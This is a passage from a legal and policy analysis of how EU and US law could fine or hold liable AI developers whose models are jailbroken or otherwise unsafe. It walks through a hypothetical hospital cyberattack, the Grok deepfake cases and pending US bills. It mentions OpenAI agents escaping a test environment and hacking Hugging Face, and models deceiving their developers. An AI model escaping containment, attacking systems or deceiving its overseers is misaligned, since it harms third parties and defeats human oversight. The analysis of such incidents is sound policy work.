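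The patient has a good answer to that comparison. This developer added safeguards against precisely this use and presumably advertised them, whereas knives are sold without any mechanism meant to stop stabbings. The public can probably expect a company not to leave a universal jailbreak open for 40 days after learning of it, even though people can't reasonably expect safeguards to stop every attack, especially if the developer openly admits that they won't. This argument is plausible, but no European court has settled the question.

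The rules on timing also help her. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale, but not if the defect comes from missing safety updates that the manufacturer could still supply. The developer of a hosted model can always supply them. It also could not easily argue that the defect was undiscoverable, because the test is whether anyone could have found it with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, and a researcher had found it by day 40.

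A manufacturer owes full compensation even if a third party's act combined with the defect to cause the damage, so the criminal's role does not reduce the developer's liability to the victim. The directive's preamble gives the example of a third party exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. The developer can try to recover money from the criminal, but may get little.

The patient will probably struggle most to prove causation. She may never learn that the attacker used an AI model. If she does, she must connect the model's answers to the attack, and the developer will argue that an open-weight model would have given the same help. The directive makes proof somewhat easier. Once she presents a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its record of the attacker's conversations. If the developer refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court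 can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that the defect or link is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

She can recover only certain kinds of loss, and the hospital probably cannot recover anything:

| Loss | Covered by the directive? |
| --- | --- |
| The patient's physical injury, with resulting costs and lost earnings | Yes |
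| Psychological harm that doctors recognise as a medical condition | Yes |
| Private photographs that the attack destroys on someone's home computer | Yes, if there is a material loss, such as the cost of recovering them |
| The hospital's damaged equipment and lost income | No, because the hospital is not a natural person and the equipment is for professional use |
| Patients' records that the attacker copies and publishes | Not by itself, because a privacy violation is not one of the listed kinds of damage |

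The last row shows a serious gap. Even if the directive had applied in Mexico, it would have done little for the people whose records were taken from government computers. Data protection law may help them, but their claim would usually be against the organisation that held the data.

Prompt injection fits the directive better. If hidden instructions on a web page make an agent delete a family's photographs, the product has failed its user and destroyed private data, and the family knows which product to blame.

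The new directive removes the old €500 minimum for property damage and countries' option to cap a manufacturer's total liability for identical products at €70 million or more. A developer can't exclude liability in its terms of service. Liability has no upper limit comparable to the AI Act's 3 percent, but each claimant has to prove her own loss, and a single injury claim might come to a few hundred thousand euros.

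National parliaments must write the directive into their own law by 9 December 2026. Germany's government approved a bill in December 2025 to replace its Product Liability Act of 1989. In a country that misses the deadline, the patient cannot rely directly on the directive against a private company. But judges there must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and she might have a claim against the state for its delay.

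### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, comes closest to a general duty to patch. Manufacturers must fix vulnerabilities "without delay", provide free security updates, test their products regularly, and publish a policy for receiving reports of flaws. They must do this throughout a support period that is normally at least five years. They may not sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities.

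These duties apply only to products that go on the market or change substantially on or after 11 December 2027. The model in the example was released almost a year earlier, so the duties do not cover it unless it changes substantially. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, including those in older products.

A researcher's report is not active exploitation, so nothing would be due on day 0. Once the developer learns on day 40 that a criminal has used the jailbreak, it would have 24 hours to send an early warning to a national cybersecurity team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It would have to send a fuller notification within 72 hours of learning of the misuse, by day 43, and a final report within 14 days of the fix, by day 74. That is more than six weeks before the final report deadline under the AI Act's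 Code.

All this assumes that the Cyber Resilience Act covers the model, which depends on how people access it. The Act applies to hardware and software products, including any remote processing that the manufacturer designs and the product needs to perform its functions. If the developer sells a desktop coding assistant that sends every request to a model on the developer's servers, the assistant is a product and the model is probably part of it. If people use the same model only through a website, it is probably a service outside the Act. The NIS2 Directive sets security duties for many online services, but these protect the services' own networks and have little bearing on what a customer gets a model to write.

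A jailbreak also has to count as a vulnerability. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and EU law's definition of a cyber threat includes events that could harm "other persons" as well as networks and their users. On a broad reading, this covers a jailbreak that helps someone attack a hospital. But the rest of the Act is mainly about attacks on or through the product, such as a hacker taking over a camera. Prompt injection clearly fits that description. It is doubtful whether a jailbreak that helps with hacking does, and one that unlocks help with a biological weapon seems a worse fit still, because vulnerabilities are reported to cybersecurity teams.

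A manufacturer that breaks the main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In the example, the maximum is €1.25 billion. The article that sets these fines does not apply until December 2027 either. Until then, the reporting duty is legally binding, but breaking it does not carry the Act's own fines.

If the same events happened in 2028 with a newly released desktop assistant, 60 days would be very hard to describe as "without delay" unless the developer had put a temporary block in place early. The Act sets no number of days, but this would be the clearest case in European law for penalising a slow repair.

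### Enforcement so far

As far as public records show, the Commission has not yet fined a developer under Article 101, a power it has had for only about four months. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes draft rules for evaluating models and for the procedure that leads to a fine, so officials have also had to set up the process.

The information requests that the Commission has made public concern a different problem, sexualised deepfakes, and were made under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. An EU ban on AI systems that create sexualised images of identifiable people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. The Commission sent questions to Google Play, Google Search, Apple's App Store and Meta to coincide with the ban, according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes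 Takes Effect*. Such requests can lead to an investigation, but they don't imply that a company has broken the law.

The ban came out of the closest Europe has come to a penalty case over weak safeguards. It involved Grok, xAI's chatbot, which also runs inside Elon Musk's social network X. Just before Christmas 2025, Grok gained a button for editing images, according to Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni, după scandalul „deepfake”-urilor generate de Grok*. Users began asking it to undress people in real photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives an estimate by a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images.

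Users could do this with a photograph and a few plain words, without a jailbreak, because Grok's safeguards were missing or very weak. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users. A regulator would find it much easier to prove carelessness in this case than against a developer whose safeguards had withstood months of testing.

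The Commission opened an investigation of X in January 2026. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their own services, and allows fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one had rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is part of X's service, or at least a related system, and that X should have included it. The Commission had still not reached a decision by early December.

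In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, and in July 2026 it accepted the company's proposed remedies, as Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026) reports. That case concerned older problems, including misleading verification badges, so the fine was not a penalty for Grok.

In Britain, which is no longer in the EU, the regulator Ofcom is investigating X under the Online Safety Act. According to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom opened the case on 12 January and can impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, a court can also order internet providers to block a site. On 3 February, according to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom determined that xAI, which developed the model, was outside its jurisdiction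 in the case. The investigation continued against X, the platform that carried the images.

In February Ofcom also announced that its researchers would audit X and Grok using accounts they controlled. In October it dropped the part of the case about protecting children from pornography, after X fixed a fault that had let some unverified accounts see age-restricted material. The fault, which Ofcom had found during its inquiry, was not directly connected to the Grok reports. In December the main questions about illegal images were still open, and Ofcom had made no finding against X.

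The scandal led to some changes. The News' *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* mentions new restrictions on Grok, but also repeats a Reuters finding that the chatbot had still produced sexualised images when users said the subjects had not consented. EU legislators passed their ban within the year, faster than either regulator reached a decision under existing law. Vergnolle doubts that adding new rules is better than enforcing the old ones. The record so far supports her, although the ban settles whether such tools are lawful.

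Neither investigation would be much of a precedent for the hospital case. Both concern a platform's duties over illegal material that people share on it, while the criminal in the hospital case used a model in private to write attack code. The law firm Katten says that a chatbot falls outside the British Act if users interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. The investigations do suggest how long such a case might take. If two regulators need more than ten months for plainly illegal images and a product with hardly any safeguards, a dispute over whether 60 days was too long could easily last for years.

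### Costs and delayed releases

Developers complain that the rules are expensive and vague. The law firm Latham & Watkins calls the Code's obligations extensive, warns that they may conflict with companies' existing processes, and notes that the criteria for reporting serious incidents remain unclear. Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025, arguing it went beyond the AI Act. Google signed but warned that some requirements could slow approvals and expose trade secrets.

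The complaint about cost is weak for the largest developers. According to the European Commission, the safety chapter applies to only a few providers, and most of them already test their models, write system cards and run bounty programmes. The Code also allows a lighter process for a model that is no more dangerous than one the developer has already assessed, and smaller companies can give less detail. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a minimum standard that may shape expectations elsewhere. If it does, one set of documents could satisfy several governments.

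The complaint about vagueness is stronger. A developer cannot know in advance whether a particular jailbreak makes its risk unacceptable, or how many days the Commission would consider reasonable. One incident could also lead to fines under two laws, up to the ceilings above of €1.5 billion and €1.25 billion, before any damages. Regulators would have to keep the total proportionate, and courts could reduce it, but a company's lawyers will still advise caution. The Commission could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing examples of jailbreaks it considers serious and the response it expects to each.

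A cautious developer may release a model in Europe later than elsewhere, or not at all. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU months after its American release in 2023 because of regulators' data protection concerns, and Apple held back AI features in the EU in 2024, blaming competition rules. Neither case is evidence against the AI Act. The Code itself adds little delay. A new signatory must approve its safety framework at least two weeks before release, and the AI Office can let a developer acting in good faith submit its full model report up to 15 business days late if an interim version arrives on time. Most of the remaining delay would come from testing, which a careful developer would do anyway.

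Delaying a model's release only in Europe would be a poor way to protect Europeans from jailbreaks. A criminal in another country could use the American release to attack a European hospital while the hospital's security staff waited for access to the model. Europeans gain more when the threat of a fine leads a developer to fix a jailbreak sooner, because a fix on the developer's servers normally protects every country at once.

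## American statutes and bills: what they would penalise

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 55 of the EU's AI Act. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, but these mostly penalise developers for failing to publish plans or report incidents. A developer could obey all three and still release a model with weak safeguards. Several bills in Congress would go further, but none had become law by early December 2026.

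### State frontier laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report on each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Only the state attorney general can enforce these duties, by suing for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $50 billion a year.

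A jailbreak does not by itself count as a critical safety incident. The developer has to report harm from a catastrophic risk, thefts of parameters or losses of control that lead to injury or death, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Cyberattacks count only if the model conducts them without meaningful human oversight. Even if the attacker in Mexico had caused more than $1 billion of damage, the breaches might not have met this definition, because a person was directing Claude.

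Weak safeguards can still lead to a fine indirectly, because SB 53 penalises a developer that breaks its own framework. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 without independent confirmation that its final repair worked, but California could fine it for that only if OpenAI had promised such a check in its framework. The 448 universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI found in Grok 4.5 would likewise not be a violation unless SpaceXAI had promised stronger safeguards. This gives developers a reason to promise little, although SB 53 at least discourages them from exaggerating their safeguards, because it also penalises materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It excuses honest and reasonable mistakes.

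The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The final version, which takes effect in January 2027, drops the ban and largely follows SB 53. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

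Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to *United States*, a survey of frontier rules by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. An auditor could catch a developer that skipped the tests it had promised. But IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* says all three state laws centre on disclosure, incident reports and whistleblower protection, with maximum penalties ranging from $1 million to $3 million. None of these provisions sets a required level of jailbreak resistance that an auditor could test for.

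The two California bills that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 also concern the people who check AI systems. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state recognise private bodies to assess AI models, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register and follow rules of conduct. Neither bill, as introduced, set a fine for releasing a model that people could jailbreak.

California came closest to such a fine in 2024 with SB 1047. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a very large model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. "Materially enable" would have covered a model that helped a human attacker. The attorney general could have sought up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model,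 and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. A first penalty for a model that took $200 million of computing could have reached $20 million. But these penalties would have applied only if the violation had done harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, so some careless releases would have gone unpenalised.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not people used them for anything risky, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, also written by state senator Scott Wiener, which left out the earlier bill's ban on risky releases.

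### California's suit against OpenAI

Older laws that do not mention AI may let a state act against weak safeguards more directly. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July incident in which its agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by failing to secure and monitor its tests. He called the attack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major developer has found.

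California is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Bonk's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If each of the 80 incidents were one violation, the total would be only $200,000. If a court counted every Californian whom OpenAI had misled about its safety, 400 people would reach SB 53's limit of $1 million. The other remedies could cost OpenAI far more. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says that Bonta also wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones.

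No outsider jailbroke a model in this case. But if Bonta wins on the claim that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive, a state could make the same argument against a developer that advertised strong safeguards while knowing that public techniques defeated them. The court has not yet ruled on any of this.

### Federal review without a licensing law

Federal review before release is officially voluntary, and President Trump's order of 2 June rules out mandatory licensing, but in practice the review has come close to an approval requirement. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says a bill that would require approval before release would in effect write the administration's current approach into law.

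A licence normally states its conditions and the grounds on which the government can revoke it. A person close to Anthropic said that officials had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, but the Commerce Department forced it offline three days later. Developers currently face many of the burdens of a licensing system without the legal protection of a licence.

In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord relies largely on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. Trump called it "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. In October Trump named Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force",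 Gizmodo reported. The Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

The accord is voluntary, so it sets no fine for missing that deadline. A developer that missed it would still have to consider the export controls that the Commerce Department used in June. The deadline is only for hiring an auditor, so a company could meet it before the auditor had examined anything. Auditors will learn little about jailbreaks unless they can attack the safeguards themselves, as UK AISI does.

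An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency had also opened an industry-wide inquiry covering Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The FTC has not accused any of the companies of breaking the law.

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and it has long used this power against companies with poor data security. It generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of that rule, but once it has obtained an order against the company, it can seek more than $50,000 for each breach of the order. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. Prompt injection fits this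 test fairly well because the victim is usually the developer's customer. Jailbreaks fit less well because the victim may never have dealt with the developer. The FTC could more easily pursue a developer for making a false claim about its safeguards.

### What the federal bills would do

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published on 4 June. They introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill in July. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), its main provisions would require developers to publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks, report incidents, and submit to reviews by independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that the government would license. IAPP reports that the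 June draft would have allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a failure that lasted 60 days could have cost $60 million, compared with $1 million for one violation of SB 53.

The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a developer's work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that developers that did not comply could face civil or criminal penalties. Trahan revised the bill in November. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three most serious bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

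The SAFE AI Act is a draft bill from Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. According to a press release from Jacobs' office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would also impose civil penalties for violations. If the standards included resistance to jailbreaks, this would be the first American law that a developer could break simply by releasing a model with weak safeguards.

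The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This clearly covers an agent that escapes a test and hacks another company. It less clearly covers a jailbreak, in which the model does what its user intends but not what its developer intends. The final text will need to specify whose intention counts.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service. It would require developers to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model, based on tests by independent organisations. A regulator could refuse approval until the developer fixed a known weakness, without proving negligence or waiting for harm. But approval would depend on what testers knew at the time. UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds and still expected to find more jailbreaks.

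The AI Kill Switch Act has the largest stated fines. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could fine a developer up to $2 million a day if it lacked the ability to shut its model down, and up to $20 million a day if it defied an order to do so. A company that defied an order for 18 days, the length of the June export controls, could owe $360 million. Neither fine depends on how well the safeguards work, so a developer whose model was badly insecure but could be reliably shut down would owe nothing unless it disobeyed an order.

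According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would cover a system that cost over $100 million to train and, if the operator offers it to others, earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Read literally, the revenue test excludes every new model, including Fable 5, which had been on sale for less than four days when the government acted. CISA would write the detailed rules and might avoid this problem by treating all versions of Claude as one system. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the bill.

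Anthropic has written its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that large developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans, report major incidents and admit outside evaluators. The evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill. The government could block a model only if officials could foresee that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control might soon do over $1 billion of damage or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. Even then, the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

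| Measure | What leads to a penalty or block | Who acts | Maximum sanction | Does an insecure release count by itself? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, California, in force | Missing or false documents, unreported incidents, breaking one's own framework | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | No |
| RAISE Act, New York, from January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
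| SB 315, Illinois | Failures of disclosure or reporting, and of annual audits from 2028 | The state | Within the states' range of $1 million to $3 million | No |
| SB 1047, California, vetoed in 2024 | Unreasonable risk of critical harm, missing protections | State attorney general | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent | Only if the risk was unreasonable, and it caused harm or an imminent threat |
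| FRONTIER Act | Missing plans, reports or reviews; defying an emergency order | Commerce Department | Suspension, civil or criminal penalties | Only if it creates an imminent catastrophic risk |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Failing government standards | Commerce Department | Civil penalties, blocked release | Yes, if the standards cover safeguards |
| MONITOR Act | Releasing a model without approval | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Refusal of approval | It could justify a refusal |
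| AI Kill Switch Act | No means of shutdown; defying an order | DHS | $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order | No |
| Anthropic's draft | Near-term risk above $1 billion or 50 people | Commerce Department, through a federal judge | Court order halting the model | Only above that threshold |

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two other proposals that bear directly on jailbreaks. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has a separate plan, also called the SAFE AI Act, which would ban software meant to bypass AI safety controls. It would penalise people who make jailbreaking tools and, without an exception for research, could also penalise testers such as FAR.AI. A framework from Senator Maria Cantwell would make developers report failures of critical safeguards, which would give a regulator the dates it needs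 to penalise slow repairs.

In September the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, was negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar that would have given developers a duty of care. According to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, companies would have had to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked some unsafe models, and companies could have challenged those decisions in court. The bill came close to penalising careless release, but the senators had not published its text.

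### Fable 5 under two of the bills

If the FRONTIER Act had been in force in June 2026, Anthropic would probably not have owed a fine for missing plans or tests, because it had published a system card, paid for more than 1,000 hours of bug-bounty testing and let government testers examine Fable 5. Commerce Secretary Lutnick would have needed to find an imminent catastrophic risk before suspending the model.

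That would have been difficult on the public facts. The July text from Trahan's office, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), borrows much of its definition of catastrophic risk from SB 53. Like SB 53, it covers a cyberattack if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. Amazon's researchers had asked Fable 5 to repair code and received descriptions of flaws, which a person would then have had to use. The technique might have posed a catastrophic risk if it had made the model carry out whole attacks alone, but nobody has shown that it did.

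The text also excludes information that is publicly accessible in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". This would have helped Anthropic with the published vulnerabilities in Amazon's test, but not with the flaws that the researchers had planted in new code. Anthropic's main argument, that weaker models could find the same flaws, would not have counted under this exclusion, because those are foundation models too. The exclusion therefore ignores what competing models already offer, which is the most important comparison when judging uplift. It may still be the right rule for a statute, since otherwise a developer could excuse an insecure model by pointing to others already on the market.

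Lutnick would have made the finding himself, so he could have issued a weak order and left Anthropic to fight it. Unless Congress had also narrowed the export-control law, he could have ignored the new power and sent the same letter he sent in June.

Anthropic's draft would have changed the outcome much more. The Commerce Department would have had to convince a judge that Fable 5 posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. By Anthropic's account, officials had only verbal evidence and weaker models could do the same work, so a judge would very probably have ruled against the department. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have stayed online while Anthropic worked on a fix, and other federal agencies could not have suspended them.

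Anthropic was hurt by the June order and, unsurprisingly, proposed a law that would have prevented it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft would make it harder to stop a dangerous release. He is right, but the June order shows why some added difficulty would be welcome. Needing a judge's approval would have forced officials to write down their evidence. The damage threshold is harder to defend. Baker Botts points out that none of the incidents developers have disclosed reached $1 billion in damage or caused widespread deaths. A jailbreak that let criminals rob hundreds of small hospitals might not meet the threshold either.

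By 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had moved somewhat away from the draft. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes his new outline, which includes independent safety tests and government authority to block models that fail them.

### Objections and replies

Laws of this kind may take effect too late to matter. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, which would be September 2028 if Congress passed it in March 2027. UK AISI estimates that open-weight models match the best closed models on cyber tasks within four to seven months, so by then anyone could probably download models well beyond Fable 5. House Speaker Mike Johnson, however, said in September that Congress could not rush AI legislation.

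The sponsors would start with emergency powers. The commerce secretary could issue halting orders almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act became law, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require rules within 90 days. But 18 months of emergency powers without safety standards would leave developers almost as uncertain as they were in June. Congress could instead begin with duties that need no new technical standard, such as testing against public jailbreaks and retesting after a serious failure.

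Developers also object to following many different state laws. The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new obligations in the areas it covered, which is called pre-emption. A reasonable democratic argument for pre-emption is that a hosted model usually has one set of safeguards, so a strict law in California can affect users in Texas, who have no vote there. Lieu told companies the choice was between federal rules and rules from 50 states, though he too would reject a federal law that stopped states from doing more.

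Opponents of pre-emption reply that Congress might replace working state laws with something weaker. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought its pre-emption would make it harmful overall. The advocacy group ARI (2026) and more than a dozen others urged senators to set a federal minimum that states could exceed. Trahan adopted that approach in her November revision, and neither the SAFE AI Act nor the MONITOR Act would pre-empt stronger state laws. The three existing state laws are also so similar that companies can't plausibly claim that following them all is very difficult, although this would change if California adopted much stricter rules.

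Another worry is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Anthropic's draft obviously raises this concern, as does any system in which developers choose and pay their own auditors. In its letter, ARI asks for government standards and compulsory, independent audits. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest towards this by using government testers. That reduces the industry's influence but increases the administration's, and the June order led to suspicions that officials were punishing a company they disliked. Developers should therefore be able to appeal to a court, whoever does the testing.

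Critics also suspect that large companies want expensive rules to keep out small competitors. Revenue and spending thresholds largely address this concern by exempting start-ups until they are very large. SB 53's main duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, and Anthropic's published framework would cover only companies with at least that much annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual AI research spending.

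The administration's main argument is competition with China. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the administration's policy since 2025 as removing regulation it sees as an obstacle to winning the AI race. American penalties would not slow a company in Beijing, which might release an equally capable open-weight model while an American developer waited for approval. Schiff replies that voluntary promises fail because a company that spends more on safety risks falling behind, and that sensible rules need not make the country less competitive.

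The argument about China is strongest against long approval delays and much weaker against duties to test safeguards and repair them quickly, which take far less time. The 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic attributes to the Chinese state relied on an American model, so better safeguards on American models are partly a defence against China.

### The Congress that sits from January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Trump has repeatedly rejected demands for more regulation and has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted and every Democrat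 was in favour, supporters would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

Some Republicans might join them. Maloy is a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Lieu, and a new cross-party AI safety caucus in the House has more than two dozen members. However, Obernolte has not signed on to Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which would no longer block stricter state laws. Winning back Republicans may require restoring some pre-emption, which would lose Democratic support.

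Bills that do not pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Lieu wants a vote on his before then. From January he will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats, which should help him get the bill onto the agenda if he has to reintroduce it. Senator Bernie Sanders plans to bring back a much more drastic bill that would ban "superintelligence". According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, it would let the government break up companies and imprison executives. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, will enter the House and has proposed independently verified safety standards, with fines for breaking them.

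States could act sooner than Congress. On 18 November, California published recommendations for new safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026). In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin explains that the plan would let the state order a model shut down in an emergency and place every major developer under independent evaluators. He strongly supports the plan and thinks it could pass before any federal bill. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of both houses of the state legislature, which returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through. Wiblin considers a court challenge a bigger threat to the plan than pre-emption by Congress.

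## Civil liability: negligence, strict liability and safe harbours

Civil penalties go to the state and shutdown orders don't compensate victims, so someone whom a criminal harms with a jailbroken model has to sue. In the United States, that mostly means relying on tort law, the rules on compensation for injury that judges in each state have built up case by case.

Suppose the hospital in the European example is in Ohio, with the same timetable: a report of the jailbreak on day 0, the attack on day 40 and the repair on day 60. The criminal owes the patient compensation but may never be found, or may have no money. The developer is much easier to find and much richer.

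### A negligence claim, step by step

The patient would probably sue for negligence, which applies even without legislation on AI. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) says that developers already have a duty to take reasonable care towards everyone they foreseeably put at risk. The patient must show that the developer owed her this duty and breached it, and that the breach caused her injury.

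Her injury is physical, which helps with the first step. The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence law protects people from purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. A supplier that lost a week's sales to the hospital would have a weaker claim than the patient. So would people whose records a thief copied, although stolen data is the best-documented harm from jailbreaks so far.

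Judges can also refuse to recognise a duty for reasons of policy, however foreseeable the harm. They have ruled, for example, that car dealers need not check whether their customers have valid driving licences. A developer would cite such cases, while the patient would cite a 2008 decision in which Florida's supreme court held that an organisation keeping anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. Most people use frontier models harmlessly, as they do cars. But this developer had decided that help with hacking was dangerous enough to block, so it is harder for the developer to argue that it had no duty to block such help competently.

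To decide whether a developer breached its duty of care, the court compares it with a reasonably careful developer. Judges treat violating a safety statute as powerful evidence of carelessness and give similar weight to a failure to follow industry practice, so competitors' safeguards matter. FAR.AI's public techniques produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two leading models and none in two others, so a lawyer suing over either of the weaker models could argue that better protection was clearly feasible. In the hospital case, the patient's best evidence is the 40 days between the warning and the attack.

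To prove causation, the patient must show that the criminal needed the model and that reasonable care by the developer would have prevented the harm. If the developer skipped a retest before release, she must show that the retest would have found this jailbreak and led to a repair. A slow repair is easier to connect to the harm, because a fix on day 10 would have blocked the technique used on day 40. The developer would reply that the criminal could have found a variant or downloaded an open-weight model.

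Ramakrishnan expects courts to give plaintiffs some leeway in proving causation. In a well-known 1998 case, a federal appeals court reasoned that if conduct is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the carelessness caused it. This would help a patient who can show that the criminal used the developer's model, though it would do much less for one who suspects AI was involved but can't say which model.

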